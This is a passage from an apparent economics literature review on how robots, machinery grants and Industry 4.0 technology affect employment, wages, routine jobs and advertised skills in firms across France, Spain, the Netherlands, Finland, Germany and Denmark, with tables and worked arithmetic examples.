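The calculation leaves out jobs in other industries. For instance, if robots make car parts cheaper, car makers may sell more cars and hire more people. The calculation also relies on comparing firms that chose whether to buy robots, without an instrument like those in the regional studies.

Koch and colleagues found a similar pattern in Spain. They estimated that firms without robots lose 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of their industry's sales rises from zero to one half. These firms also became more likely to close. The researchers estimated that the movement of workers to more productive firms accounted for a third of the productivity gains from robots in Spanish manufacturing, and that improvements within the adopting firms accounted for the rest.

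### Why another French study found industry gains

Using French data for 1995 to 2017, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion about industries in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*. They also found that firms lose workers when their competitors automate, but estimated that employment rose in the industry as a whole.

They studied a wider range of machinery, including computer-controlled machine tools and automatic conveyors as well as robots. They also tried to separate the effect of better machines from other causes of growth by using firms' existing links to foreign suppliers. Suppose one French firm has always bought its machines from a German supplier and another from an Italian one. If the German supplier gains market share in the rest of Europe, its machines have probably become better or cheaper, for reasons unrelated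 to either French firm. The German supplier's customer then has more reason to automate, and the researchers can check whether it grows faster.

By this method, a 10% increase in automation raised a firm's employment by 3.7% and its industry's employment by 9.3%. If rivals lost workers, the industry would be expected to gain less than the firm. The industry figure is higher partly because it includes firms that opened or closed. For existing firms alone, the industry figure is 5.9%, with a margin of error wide enough to include 3.7%.

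The industry-level employment gains appeared only where French firms faced strong competition from imports. In other industries, investment had no significant effect on total employment. Aghion and colleagues attribute this difference to where the competitors that lose business are located. If a French toolmaker automates and takes orders from another French toolmaker, the second firm's job losses offset the first firm's gains in French statistics. If the competitor is German, the job losses fall outside those statistics. The individual firms that invested grew in both kinds of industry, which supports this explanation.

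If Aghion and colleagues are right, competition between firms still eliminates jobs, but some of those jobs are abroad. A country can therefore gain factory jobs from automation even if employment in the industry falls worldwide.

Neither French study directly tests the other, because Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo examined robot purchases over five years, while Aghion and colleagues examined many kinds of machines over two decades. Some of those machines may replace fewer workers than robots do. Aghion and colleagues' design is better at separating cause from coincidence, but it works only for firms that import equipment. Robot purchases are a narrower measure and closer to what people usually mean by automation.

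### Which firms adopt robots

In France, 13% of the firms in the top 1% of their industry by sales adopted robots, and almost none in the bottom fifth did. Spanish exporters were more likely to adopt them than Spanish firms that sold only at home. Among equally productive Spanish firms, those with more highly skilled workers were less likely to adopt them, probably because more of their work was hard to automate.

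American plants show a similar pattern. In *Robot Hubs and the Use of Robotics in US Manufacturing Establishments*, Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2025) found that plants with robots were larger than plants without them and spent more on equipment, including computers. A larger share of their employees were production workers, average pay was lower, and labour received a smaller share of the plants' output. This comparison cannot show whether the robots lowered pay, because plants with many production workers may have had lower average pay before they bought robots.

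A plant is also more likely to have robots if other plants in the same industry and urban area have them. Managers may learn from their neighbours, or the area may have specialists who can install and repair the machines. Some of the differences between plants with and without robots may therefore come from where the plants are located.

Firms choose whether and when to buy robots, so a simple comparison of firms with and without them can make robots look better or worse for employment than they are. A firm that wins a large contract may buy robots and hire people at the same time, and the robots would then appear to have created the new jobs. Rising wage costs may also lead a firm to buy robots while cutting jobs that it might have cut anyway.

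There is good evidence that wage costs influence adoption. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, matches robot imports to manufacturing plants between 1992 and 2021. It mainly compares similar firms on opposite sides of a state border, where the minimum wage differs but other conditions are much the same. A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to its average rate. For example, if 5% of plants would otherwise have adopted robots, about 5.4% would do so after the increase. The task model predicts an effect in this direction.

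Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), in *Firm-Level Automation*, found that Dutch firms that automate have faster employment growth than those that do not, but that their growth slowed markedly around the time they automated. The choice of comparison can therefore change the apparent effect of automation. Suppose an automating firm's employment grew by 5% a year before it automated and by 3% afterwards, while employment at other firms grew by 1% throughout. Automation appears to create jobs when the firm is compared with the others, even though the firm's own growth fell by two percentage points. The slowdown in the Dutch firms contrasts with the gains in the robot studies, although the study's data cover many industries and kinds of automation.

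### Grants for machines in Finland

*Winners and Losers of Technology Grants* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025) is the closest study to an ideal experiment, in which researchers would give machines to some firms at random and compare them with the rest. It examines grants in Finland that the European Union and the Finnish government jointly fund for small and medium-sized manufacturers. A typical grant is €80,000 and covers 15% to 35% of the cost of new equipment chosen by the firm, such as a robot, a laser cutter or a computer-controlled machine tool.

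Every applicant wanted to invest, which removes one of the main differences between adopters and other firms. Officials screened firms informally before they applied and then rejected about 15% of applications. Some of the reasons had little to do with a firm's prospects, such as late paperwork, a request for a second-hand machine or a local budget that had run out. Other reasons, such as tax debts, could easily affect later growth, so the researchers needed to find successful and rejected applicants that had looked equally promising.

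They did this with the evaluations that officials wrote about each application. Software converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning, much as Autor and Thompson did with task descriptions. A second program, trained on the officials' decisions, estimated each application's probability of winning a grant from its evaluation. The researchers then adjusted for this probability when they compared winners with losers. For example, one winner and one loser both had a probability of 0.94. The winner planned to buy a flatbed laser, and the loser a computer-controlled engraver that the official expected to improve quality and speed up deliveries.

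Firms that won a grant and firms that applied but lost had similar trends in investment, employment and education before they applied. The table shows the estimated effects of winning a grant over the following five years.

| Outcome | Effect of winning a grant |
|---|---|
| Employment | +23% |
| Revenue | about +30% |
| Average education of workers | −0.004 years |
| Revenue per worker | No detectable change |
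| Labour share | No detectable change |

The education estimate is precise enough to rule out that the machines raised workers' average education by more than 0.15 years. Average education rose by about 0.4 years over the period at winners and losers alike, but the machines did not speed this up. The share of production workers did not change either.

The losing firms were somewhat smaller and had asked for less money, and officials may have known things about them that they did not write down. Hirvonen and colleagues therefore also compared winners with similar firms that had never applied, used a change in the size limit that gave small firms priority, and studied large investments made without grants. All three analyses gave similar results for employment and skills.

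### Why the machines did not replace workers

Most of the Finnish firms wanted to make more products or different ones. In their applications, 74% mentioned expansion, 31% new products and 30% better quality. Only 14% mentioned saving labour or making workers more productive. Applicants might have played down job cuts to please officials, but some of the same firms reported similar aims in a confidential survey. There, 43% rated solutions for particular customers as a very important aim of innovation, and 21% rated lower labour costs as very important.

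The firms' later actions fit these plans. Winners became more likely to export, introduced new products and dropped old ones. Their prices did not fall and may have risen by almost 30%, although the price data are noisy. Prices would be expected to fall if the firms had mainly cut costs.

The researchers visited a maker of pistons for industrial engines that had bought a computer-controlled machine tool, a robotic arm and a measuring device. The arm took over some tasks, but the firm bought the equipment mainly to make larger and lighter pistons that its old machines could not produce. Demand for any one type of piston was limited, so the firm grew by adding new types. Its production workers learned to run the new machines, so their skills changed even though their formal education did not change significantly.

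In the task model, these investments look more like better tools and new tasks than like automation. The steady labour share supports this reading, because automation should have reduced it. A few firms set out to save labour without changing their products. Employment grew less in these firms and average education seemed to rise, but there were too few of them for a reliable estimate.

### Whether small subsidized firms are typical

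The average firm in the Finnish study had 17 employees, and most made specialized goods in small batches, so they had few units over which to spread the cost of automating a task. A car plant that makes the same weld a million times a year has a much stronger reason to replace welders than a workshop that makes 50 parts and then switches products. One manager said he could see the case for automation in a "standardized environment" with many people doing routine work, but that his firm was different.

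Firms that won grants spent about one additional euro on machinery for each euro they received, and the losing applicants invested too. The study therefore measures what happens when firms that already have modern machines buy somewhat more, not what happens when a factory replaces a whole line of workers. A firm would probably carry out a labour-saving project without a grant if the project would pay for itself, so projects that depend on a grant may be less likely to save labour.

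Another reason for caution is that the winners may have taken orders from other firms. The researchers found little sign that winners grew at the losers' expense, since few of the new workers came from losing firms. But other firms may still have lost jobs, and many of those firms could be abroad, where the losses would not appear in Finnish records.

The study also provides little evidence about Industry 4.0, because only 5% of the firms mentioned software or other digital technology in their applications. In the rest of Finnish manufacturing, Hirvonen and colleagues found that industries that spent more on computers and software increased their share of skilled workers, but industries that spent more on machinery did not increase theirs relative to others. These are correlations, but they suggest that the grants study's finding of an unchanged skill mix may not apply to networked production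 systems.

The results are most convincing for small manufacturers that compete on variety and quality. There are many such firms, and studies of robots in large plants mostly exclude them. For a mass producer that automates to cut costs, the studies of Spanish and French robot adopters are a better guide.

### Workers who leave after automation

A firm can grow while some of its workers lose their jobs, because it may hire different people from the ones it lets go. Researchers therefore have to follow workers after they leave to see what happens to them. Bessen and colleagues did this in the Netherlands, using jumps in firms' automation spending between 2000 and 2016. They compared people who already worked at an automating firm with people at firms that automated later.

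Automation made workers more likely to leave their employer. In a 2020 draft, Bessen and colleagues estimated that over five years, workers at automating firms lost wage income equal to 10% of one year's earnings, or €4,000 in total for someone who earns €40,000 a year. This is an average over everyone who worked at the firm, including those who stayed and lost nothing.

Wage rates changed little, so most of the loss came from time without work. According to *Automatic Reaction* (2023), an earlier version of the study, unemployment and other benefits made up for only part of the loss. The effects were more gradual than those of mass layoffs, and far fewer workers lost their jobs. Automation at one firm may therefore attract little attention, even if some of its workers never recover the lost income.

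Bessen and colleagues found larger losses among workers at smaller firms, older workers and those with a middle level of education. People who had been at the firm for many years also lost more, possibly because their skills were valuable mainly to that employer or because other employers would not match their pay. Investment in computers caused no such losses, which matches the American regional study.

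These results differ from those for Germany, where workers in regions with more robots were more likely to stay at their plant, often in a new occupation. One reason may be that the Dutch study includes service firms and automation other than robots. In Finland, people who already worked at the winning firms fared about the same as those at the losing firms. Whether workers lose income seems to depend on what the employer uses the technology for and whether it can offer them other work.

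### Workers whose tasks robots take over, and their colleagues

An average for the whole firm can hide opposite effects on different workers. A welding robot can take over the welder's tasks but not those of the engineer who designs the part or the clerk who sends the invoice, and both may have more to do if the firm sells more. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen therefore divided workers at Dutch industrial firms into those whose tasks robots could take over and the rest. They found the same pattern with each of three measures: whether workers had routine blue-collar jobs, how replaceable their occupation was, and their education.

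The table shows how hourly pay changed after a firm adopted robots, first by comparing similar workers at different firms and then by comparing each worker's pay with what they earned before.

| Group of workers | Comparison across workers | Same workers over time |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whose tasks robots can do | −5.4% | −1% |
| Other workers | +3.4% | +1.5% |

The estimates are much smaller when the researchers follow the same people over time. This is mainly because, even before they had robots, adopters employed workers with unusually high earning potential in jobs that robots do not affect. Comparing these workers with people in similar jobs at other firms would attribute to robots pay that the workers would have earned anyway. The researchers found no significant change in the mix of workers after adoption. Selection therefore affects estimates for workers as it does for firms.

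The 1% pay cut was only part of the loss for workers whose tasks robots could do. They were also less likely to remain in employment and worked fewer hours. The pay figures don't capture job losses because someone without a job has no hourly wage to record. For other workers, the effects on employment and hours were generally positive.

At competing firms that had not bought robots, total employment fell, and workers whose tasks robots could do, such as welding, were worse off. Other workers' pay rose, probably because the firms that bought robots expanded and raised demand for such workers across the industry.

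## German surveys of Industry 4.0 technology linked to workers' records

The studies of Spanish, French and Dutch firms mostly measure robots and other machinery. Robot counts leave out the networks and software of Industry 4.0. They also miss most offices, shops and hospitals, which use plenty of software but few robots. In 2016, two German research institutes, the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) and ZEW, therefore asked employers how advanced their equipment was. Researchers then linked the answers to social security records, which show each worker's occupation, pay and employer.

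### The survey of 2,032 workplaces

The survey covered establishments, meaning single workplaces such as a plant or a shop, although most of the studies call them firms. Interviewers reached 6,457 establishments by telephone and completed 2,032 interviews, a response rate of 31.5% (Hanebrink, Lehmer and Müller 2021, *IAB-ZEW-Labor Market 4.0-Establishment Survey*).

The low response rate matters most if employers with old equipment were more likely to refuse. Lack of interest in the topic was the most common reason for refusing, given by 1,005 employers. Interviewers asked 176 of them whether they were refusing because digital technology played no role in their business, and 81% said no. This is reassuring, although employers who wanted to end the call may not have thought hard about their answer.

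The interviewers described three grades of technology, much like those in the later study of skills in German occupations:

| Grade | Production equipment | Office equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Drilling machine, motor vehicle | Telephone, copier |
| Digital | Computer-controlled machine tool, industrial robot | Computer, electronic checkout |
| Frontier | Smart factory, networked machines | Big-data analysis, cloud computing, online shop |

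Industrial robots are in the middle grade, so studies of robots mostly cover the generation of technology before Industry 4.0. But the frontier grade includes some fairly ordinary technology, such as the online marketplaces that shops sell through.

Managers estimated what percentage of their production equipment and what percentage of their office equipment belonged to each grade in 2016 and, from memory, in 2011. *De-Routinization in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Arntz, Genz and colleagues, 2024) combines the two answers into an average weighted by the share of blue-collar workers. For example, if 60% of a firm's workers are blue-collar, and 10% of its production equipment and 20% of its office equipment are at the frontier, its frontier share is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%.

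### Adoption by 2016

Frontier technology was still rare in 2016. The table shows the average firm's equipment:

| Grade | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 57.3% | 50.0% |
| Digital | 37.6% | 42.7% |
| Frontier | 5.1% | 7.3% |

The frontier share was somewhat higher when measured by value, at 6.9% in 2011 and 10.5% in 2016. The survey had no question about the equipment's value, so Arntz and colleagues predicted it from other data on German firms.

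They then sorted firms by the grade of equipment that grew most in value between 2011 and 2016:

| Group | Share of firms | Share of workers in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adopters (mainly manual equipment) | 44.1% | 32.0% |
| Digital adopters | 48.0% | 57.6% |
| Frontier adopters | 7.9% | 10.4% |

A "non-adopter" may have bought a lot of new equipment, as long as most of it was manual. Even at frontier adopters, frontier technology made up only 40% of the value of their equipment in 2016.

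Only 3.8% of frontier adopters described themselves as manufacturers, compared with 24.4% of non-adopters, and more than half were in knowledge-intensive services or information technology. The results for frontier adopters are therefore better evidence about offices than about factories.

Access to fast internet was the clearest predictor of which firms chose frontier over digital technology. Firms within reach of a high-speed access point were 13 percentage points more likely to choose frontier technology. Firm size and the initial mix of jobs made no clear difference.

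### Fewer routine jobs, but not at the average adopter

The social security records cover 318,316 people who worked at the surveyed firms between 2011 and 2016. Arntz and colleagues classified each person's occupation by its main type of task and analyzed the 1,660 firms that had employees throughout the period and usable answers on technology. The share of workers in routine occupations fell by 2.4 percentage points over the five years. The share in non-routine cognitive occupations rose by 1.8 points, and the share in non-routine manual occupations rose by 0.6.

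Routine jobs declined most in the combined workforce of frontier adopters and somewhat less in that of digital adopters, while the decline at non-adopters was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Arntz and colleagues gave each frontier adopter equal weight, however, the routine share rose by an average of 1.85 points, which is also statistically indistinguishable from zero. The decline in the combined workforce therefore doesn't show that frontier adopters generally used the technology to replace routine workers.

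Both results can be true because the routine share of a whole workforce depends on the sizes of the firms as well as on the mix of jobs in each. Suppose two firms have 100 workers each, and the second one doubles in size:

| | Workers before | Routine jobs before | Workers after | Routine jobs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Firm B | 100 | 20 | 200 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 80 (40%) | 300 | 100 (33%) |

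The overall routine share falls from 40% to 33%, although it stays at 60% in firm A and 20% in firm B. Arntz and colleagues call this a composition effect, and it can happen without machines replacing any workers.

They also describe a scale effect, which arises when large and small firms change differently. Suppose a firm with 190 workers cuts its share of routine jobs from 50% to 40%, while a firm with 10 workers raises its share from 50% to 60%. The average of the two firms' shares stays at 50%, but the number of routine jobs falls from 100 to 82, so the routine share across all 200 workers drops to 41%.

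A formula separates the average firm from the effects of size. Leaving out the survey weights, it is:

overall routine share = average of firms' routine shares + Σ (firm's routine share − average) × (firm's share of all workers − 1 / number of firms)

The sum is zero when all firms are the same size and negative when larger firms tend to have a smaller share of routine jobs. After firm B doubles, it has two-thirds of the workers, and the formula gives 40 + 20 × (1/3 − 1/2) − 20 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 33.3%. The first term is still 40, so the whole decline comes from the sum.

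Arntz and colleagues calculated how each part changed between 2011 and 2016. They also split the sum into differences between the three groups of adopters and differences among firms within each group. Frontier adopters' contribution to the decline in routine jobs came from differences among those firms. Scale and composition effects were both sizeable.

### Which frontier adopters drove the decline

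Among the 172 frontier adopters in the sample, the routine share at firms with 200 or more workers fell by 12.9 percentage points relative to firms with fewer than ten, after adjusting for industry, firm age and pay level. Differences in the initial workforce or in spending on frontier technology did not explain the gap.

The gap shrank to 6.2 points and lost statistical significance when Arntz and colleagues also accounted for managers' answers about changing skill needs and training. They suggest that large firms introduce technology in ways that change skill requirements more, and that these firms prepare their workers for the change. This explanation is tentative because adding dozens of variables to an analysis of only 172 firms made the estimates much less precise. The researchers also had to predict many of the answers, because each firm received only a random selection of the skills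 questions.

The composition effect was more robust and remained after every adjustment. Frontier adopters with 10 percentage points more of their workers in non-routine cognitive jobs in 2011, and 10 points fewer in routine jobs, had about 2.7% more employment growth over the next five years. This does not prove that technology caused the growth, because an engineering consultancy, for example, has few routine jobs and might have grown just as fast with its old software.

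*Frontier Technology Adopters and the Aggregate Decline of Routine Jobs*, the journal version of the study by Arntz, Genz and colleagues (2026), concludes that frontier technology is "not routine-replacing per se" and that the decline in routine jobs depends on large adopters and on adopters that had few routine jobs to begin with. In a working-paper version with the same title, Arntz, Genz and colleagues (2024) warned against drawing conclusions about the whole economy from average changes within firms.

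The study probably understates how much routine work disappeared. An occupation classed as routine in 2011 keeps that label, so the figures leave out changes within occupations. The sample also excludes firms that closed before the survey, so it misses any routine jobs lost at those firms because competitors had better technology.

### Job stability, wages and earnings

These results describe the mix of jobs but don't show what happened to the people who held them. Genz, Gregory and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Workers Adjust When Firms Adopt New Technologies?*, followed 172,714 people who worked at the surveyed firms in June 2011. The records show where these people worked over the next five years, even if they changed employers.

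The 2021 study defines frontier adopters more loosely than the 2024 study, so they make up 22% of firms instead of 7.9%. It classifies firms mainly by which grade's share of equipment rose most, while the 2024 study uses the grade that grew most in value. For example, a firm's equipment might grow in value from €1 million to €1.5 million, while its digital share rises from 60% to 62% and its frontier share from 5% to 9%. The 2021 study would count this firm as a frontier adopter because its frontier share rose more. The 2024 study would count it as a digital adopter because it added €330,000 of digital equipment and only €85,000 of frontier equipment.

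Genz and colleagues compared workers at both kinds of adopter with workers at non-adopters. They adjusted for personal characteristics, employment history and the firm's size, industry and location. Asterisks mark estimates significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome over five years, relative to non-adopters | Digital adopters | Frontier adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Days at original employer | +63* | +21 |
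| Days at other employers | −14 | +10 |
| Days unemployed | −12 | +3 |
| Wage growth of workers who stayed | +2.3 points | +2.7 points |
| Wage growth of workers who changed employer | −8.1 points* | −11.9 points* |
| Total earnings of workers who stayed | +8.8%* | +5.5% |

Workers at employers that adopted digital-grade technology kept their jobs longer, and those who stayed earned more in total. This fits the finding that German manufacturing workers in counties with many robots were more likely to stay at their plants, since robots belong to that grade.

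Genz and colleagues conclude that frontier technology mainly raised wages, while digital technology mainly made jobs more stable. The evidence for the wage difference is weak, because the estimated wage effects of the two technologies are almost the same for workers who stayed, and the estimate for frontier adopters is significant only at the 10% level.

The pay of workers who left adopters for other employers still rose, but by less than that of workers who left non-adopters. Adopters had paid better to begin with, and their former workers did not earn less in total over the five years.

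Selection accounts for much of the raw difference in job stability. Workers at digital adopters stayed 135 days longer than workers at non-adopters before any adjustment, and 63 days longer after it. Genz and colleagues do not claim that technology caused all of the remaining difference. For example, a manager who likes new technology may also be good at keeping staff.

### Stronger gains in services and IT jobs

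The gains were mostly in services:

| Outcome, relative to non-adopters | Services: digital | Services: frontier | Manufacturing: digital | Manufacturing: frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days at original employer | +63 | +19 | +39 | +27 |
| Wage growth of workers who stayed | +3.7 points | +3.8 points | +0.4 points | +1.5 points |

None of the manufacturing estimates is statistically significant. Their margins of error are about as wide as those for services, so a shortage of factory data does not explain the difference. Genz and colleagues think the results differ because service firms mainly bought office equipment, while production equipment is more likely to save labour. Even so, they found no clear losses for the average manufacturing worker.

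Workers in IT occupations gained most. They stayed 286 days longer at frontier adopters and 236 days longer at digital adopters than similar workers at non-adopters. At frontier adopters, the wages of those who stayed also grew by about 7 percentage points more. But IT workers made up only about 3% of the workforce, so these gains hardly affect the average. Production workers stayed 106 days longer at digital adopters, but their wage growth did not change significantly.

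How long workers stayed also varied with the complexity of their jobs. People in expert jobs, the most demanding of four levels in the German classification, stayed 157 days longer at digital adopters and 120 days longer at frontier adopters. Helpers, who do the simplest work, spent 99 fewer days at frontier adopters.

The clearest gains went to people with vocational training, rather than to university graduates. Wages of vocationally trained workers grew by 3 to 4 percentage points more if they stayed at an employer that adopted the technology. This is consistent with the results for experts, because many Germans reach expert jobs, such as production planning, through vocational training.

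### Firms that adopt frontier technology for the first time

Some establishments had used frontier technology for years, so their workers may already have adjusted to it. Genz and Schnabel (2021), in *Digging into the Digital Divide*, therefore studied only establishments that had none in 2011. By 2016, 271 of them had introduced it and 753 had not.

Genz and Schnabel matched each worker at the first group of employers with five workers at the second who had the same sex, level of education and main type of task, and were in the same broad age group. The matched workers' employers were in the same sector and of similar size. The researchers also used a statistical score to match workers on other characteristics, such as their wages and how often they had changed jobs. This left 62,420 workers.

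Over five years, workers at the establishments that introduced frontier technology spent 25 fewer days with their original employer and 22 more days with other employers. They spent about two more days unemployed, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average conceals large differences between groups:

| Group | Difference in days at original employer |
|---|---|
| No vocational training | −53* |
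| Vocational training | −5 |
| University degree | −84* |
| Routine manual work | +23 |
| Routine cognitive work | −18 |
| Non-routine manual work | −69* |
| Non-routine cognitive work | −53* |
| Men | −7 |
| Women | −62* |
| Production sector | −10 |
| Service sector | −46* |

The significant differences here are all among non-routine workers, although under the 2003 account of computers, routine workers should have been the most likely to leave. Genz and Schnabel think new technology may be affecting tasks that used to be safe from automation. They also suggest that older machines had already affected routine manual workers before 2011.

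Graduates spent 84 fewer days at their original employer but 76 more at other employers. Some may have left for better jobs, which would be less worrying, but the records do not show whether people resigned or were dismissed. Women fared somewhat worse, with 12 more days unemployed and 12 more outside the labour force than similar women at the other establishments.

The 62,420 workers come from at most 1,024 establishments, and colleagues tend to share their employer's good or bad fortune. The estimates are therefore probably less certain than they would be if each worker had a different employer.

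### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Workers at frontier adopters stayed 21 days longer in one study and 25 days less in the other, probably in part because the studies used different comparison groups. Genz and colleagues compared frontier adopters with firms that mainly bought manual equipment, while Genz and Schnabel compared them with all establishments without frontier technology, including many that had bought computers and robots.

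In the first study, workers at digital adopters stayed 63 days longer than those at non-adopters, and workers at frontier adopters stayed 21 days longer. Compared with those at digital adopters, workers at frontier adopters therefore stayed 42 fewer days. The two studies may agree more than their main results suggest, with jobs most stable at firms that bought conventional digital equipment.

The German studies also agree that adoption did not noticeably increase unemployment for the average worker, and that the effects in manufacturing were small. In contrast, the study of Dutch firms that automated found that workers spent more time without work. The results may differ partly because the German surveys also cover technology such as cloud software, which a firm may buy without planning to replace anyone.

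### Memory, timing and later surveys

Managers had to remember in 2016 what equipment their firms had used in 2011, and some may have guessed. To check whether this affected their results, Arntz and colleagues sorted firms only by the equipment reported for 2016, and found the same pattern in routine jobs. This check does not help with studies of first-time adoption, which rely on the 2011 answers to identify firms that had no frontier technology that year.

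The unknown date of adoption is a bigger problem, because the survey shows only that a firm's equipment changed at some point in the five years. Researchers therefore cannot compare the same workers just before and just after adoption. If a firm installed a new system in December 2015, its workers' records up to June 2016 cover four and a half years without the system and six months with it, so they would not include job losses that take several years to appear.

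In 2019, the IAB surveyed 8,345 employees from the same 2,032 establishments about the technology they used, because managers' estimates for a whole firm cannot show what each employee uses. A second wave of the employer survey ran between October 2021 and July 2022 and covered 3,003 establishments. Some of these had also taken part in 2016, so researchers can compare their answers from the two dates without relying on memory.

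*Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis* (Arntz, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) uses the survey's second wave to study how the Covid-19 pandemic affected investment in technology. The yearly rate of investment in frontier technology fell by half, and the researchers estimate that firms lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of normal investment. Without the pandemic, the frontier share of equipment would have grown 50% more between 2016 and 2022 than it did. Firms invested in tools for remote work, but the pandemic prompted almost no investment in advanced production technology.

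The second wave also predates the wide use of generative AI. Hanebrink and colleagues say the survey takes place every five years, which would put the next wave in 2026 or 2027.

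## The skills employers ask for, and how they obtain them

Economists read job advertisements to get a better idea of what employers expect workers to be able to do, because social security records do not show this. They also survey firms and workers to find out whether firms hire people who already have new skills or train their current staff.

### How researchers read job advertisements

Job sites carry too many advertisements to read by hand, so researchers use software to pick out phrases that describe skills, such as "works well with others" or "experience with Excel", and sort them into categories. Some researchers take the categories from official lists, such as the EU's ESCO classification (2022), which separates skills by how widely workers can use them. Some skills are specific to one occupation or sector, while cross-sectoral skills, such as handling data or coordinating with others,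 are useful in many industries.

Job advertisements describe the people a firm hopes to hire, so they leave out the people it already employs. If a plant teaches its 20 operators to run a new robot and hires nobody, the operators' skills change but no advertisement shows it. Firms also fill many jobs without advertising, for example by promoting someone or hiring an acquaintance of an employee.

The wording of job advertisements can also mislead. Employers leave out skills they take for granted, so an advertisement for a welder may not mention steady hands. They may also ask for more than the job needs, especially when they expect many applicants. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, studied 14 million advertisements by Chinese listed companies from 2018 to 2022 and found that firms listed more skills when they adopted AI. Part of the increase came from firms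 describing their existing requirements more precisely, so a longer list doesn't prove that the job has become more demanding.

### Danish firms before and after they automate

Hellsten, Pulito and Schroeder (2026), in *Automation and the Changing Composition of Skill Demand*, avoided some of these problems by linking advertisements to Danish records of investment, employment and training. Using firms' accounts for 2008 to 2021, they counted a firm as automating in the year of its largest investment in machinery, if that investment exceeded both €15,000 and four times the firm's yearly average. For example, a firm that spent €200,000 on machinery in 2015 and €10,000 in every other year has an average of about €24,000, so it counts as automating in 2015.

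By this definition, 4,982 firms (31% of the sample) automated. The value of their machinery roughly doubled from three years before the investment to three years after it. Import records suggest that much of the new equipment could work automatically, like robots and computer-controlled lathes. Only about a quarter of the firms were manufacturers, and the largest group was in wholesale and retail, so the results cover more than factories.

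The researchers then analyzed 58,728 advertisements that these firms had posted on Jobindex, one of Denmark's largest job sites. A language model extracted about 20 phrases from each advertisement. A second model compared the phrases with lists of keywords for 15 kinds of skill, and the researchers checked the most common matches by hand. They combined the 15 kinds into three groups:

| Group | Definition | Examples |
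|---|---|---|
| Soft skills | General skills that people mostly acquire outside formal education | Cooperation, flexibility, working independently |
| High-complexity hard skills | Skills for particular occupations that usually require higher education | Engineering, accounting, project management |
| Low-complexity hard skills | Skills for particular occupations that do not require higher education | Excel, customer service, office administration |

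Before the firms automated, soft skills made up 54% of the skills in advertisements for production and elementary jobs (simple work such as cleaning or carrying goods), compared with 43% for managers and professionals. Even so, production work probably doesn't depend more on soft skills than management does. The keyword lists were designed mainly for professional jobs, and Hellsten and colleagues concede that the lists may miss skills in operating and supervising machines. Firms also posted only about half as many advertisements per hire for production jobs as for managerial and professional jobs.

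Firms that automated had higher revenue and fewer employees than firms that never did. Hellsten and colleagues therefore compared firms that had automated with firms that automated later, as Bessen and colleagues did in the Netherlands. Before automation, trends in advertised skills and hiring did not differ significantly between the two groups.

### Changes within and between occupations

A firm's demand for a skill can rise because it advertises more jobs in occupations that use the skill, or because it asks for the skill more often within an occupation. Suppose a firm advertises for production planners and assemblers, and coordination makes up the following shares of the skills it asks for:

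| | Share of advertisements before | Coordination before | Share of advertisements after | Coordination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | 20% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Assemblers | 80% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| All advertisements | 100% | 18% | 100% | 25% |

The overall share of coordination rises by seven percentage points. Hellsten and colleagues split such changes with this formula:

change in demand = Σ (Δw × S) + Σ (w × ΔS) + Σ (Δw × ΔS)

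In this formula, w is an occupation's share of advertisements before automation, S is the skill's share within the occupation, and Δ means change. The first sum is the effect of advertising for more planners and fewer assemblers, which is 0.1 × 50 − 0.1 × 10 = 4 points. The second is the change within occupations, which is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The remaining 1 point comes from the two changes together, because the firm wants more planners and more coordination from each.

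The next table shows how much of the shift in skill demand around automation came from within-occupation change in the Danish data:

| Occupational group | Soft skills | High-complexity hard skills | Low-complexity hard skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and professionals | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Administrative and service workers | 31% | 34% | 39% |
| Production and elementary workers | 27% | 29% | 35% |

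Studies that only count how many people work in each occupation would miss this 14% to 39%. The percentages compare the sizes of the three parts, regardless of whether each is positive or negative, so they are not shares of the net change. They also come from a simple comparison of the three years before automation with the three years after, so some of the change might have happened without the new machines.

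### Why coordination can matter more

Hellsten and colleagues explain changes in skill requirements within an occupation with a version of the task model in which each task requires particular skills. Suppose an operator spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week loading machines, 8 hours coordinating with other workers and 16 hours on other tasks. Coordination takes up 20% of the week. If a robot takes over the loading, 24 hours of work remain and coordination's share rises to 33%, although the plant needs no more coordination than before.

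The plant might also need fewer operators. Five operators used to do 200 hours of work a week. The robot leaves 120 hours of work, enough for three operators, each of whom would then spend more than 13 hours a week coordinating. If the plant doesn't replace the next two operators who leave, it hires less, and the job changes for those who remain.

Automation can also add to the remaining tasks. Someone has to plan deliveries around the robot and decide what to do when it stops. If coordination becomes twice as important relative to the operator's other remaining tasks, its share rises from 33% to 50%. This can happen even in jobs where machines take over no tasks. For example, a production manager who never loaded machines may spend more time coordinating technicians and suppliers once a robot is installed.

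The model also allows for the opposite result. If the robot took over coordination and left the loading to workers, employers would ask for coordination less often. As in the model of expertise, the effect on a job depends on which tasks remain.

### More soft skills for managers, fewer new production workers

After firms automated, the share of soft skills in their advertisements for managers and professionals rose by 8 percentage points relative to firms that had not yet automated. The average advertisement in the sample lists about three skills. If that number stays constant, the increase amounts to about one more soft skill in every four advertisements.

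The increase came mainly from social skills and personal qualities such as reliability. It also appeared within narrowly defined occupations, including chief executives and business professionals, so it does not just reflect a shift towards different managerial jobs. Demand for engineering, finance and other high-complexity skills did not change significantly. The share of low-complexity hard skills seemed to fall by about 3 points, but this result does not hold under slightly different definitions of automation.

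The 8-point rise is more robust, but Hellsten and colleagues found no significant increase in demand for soft skills when they identified automation from machinery imports instead of firms' accounts. Firms that import and install their own machines may differ from those that buy through a Danish supplier, or the result may depend on how researchers measure automation.

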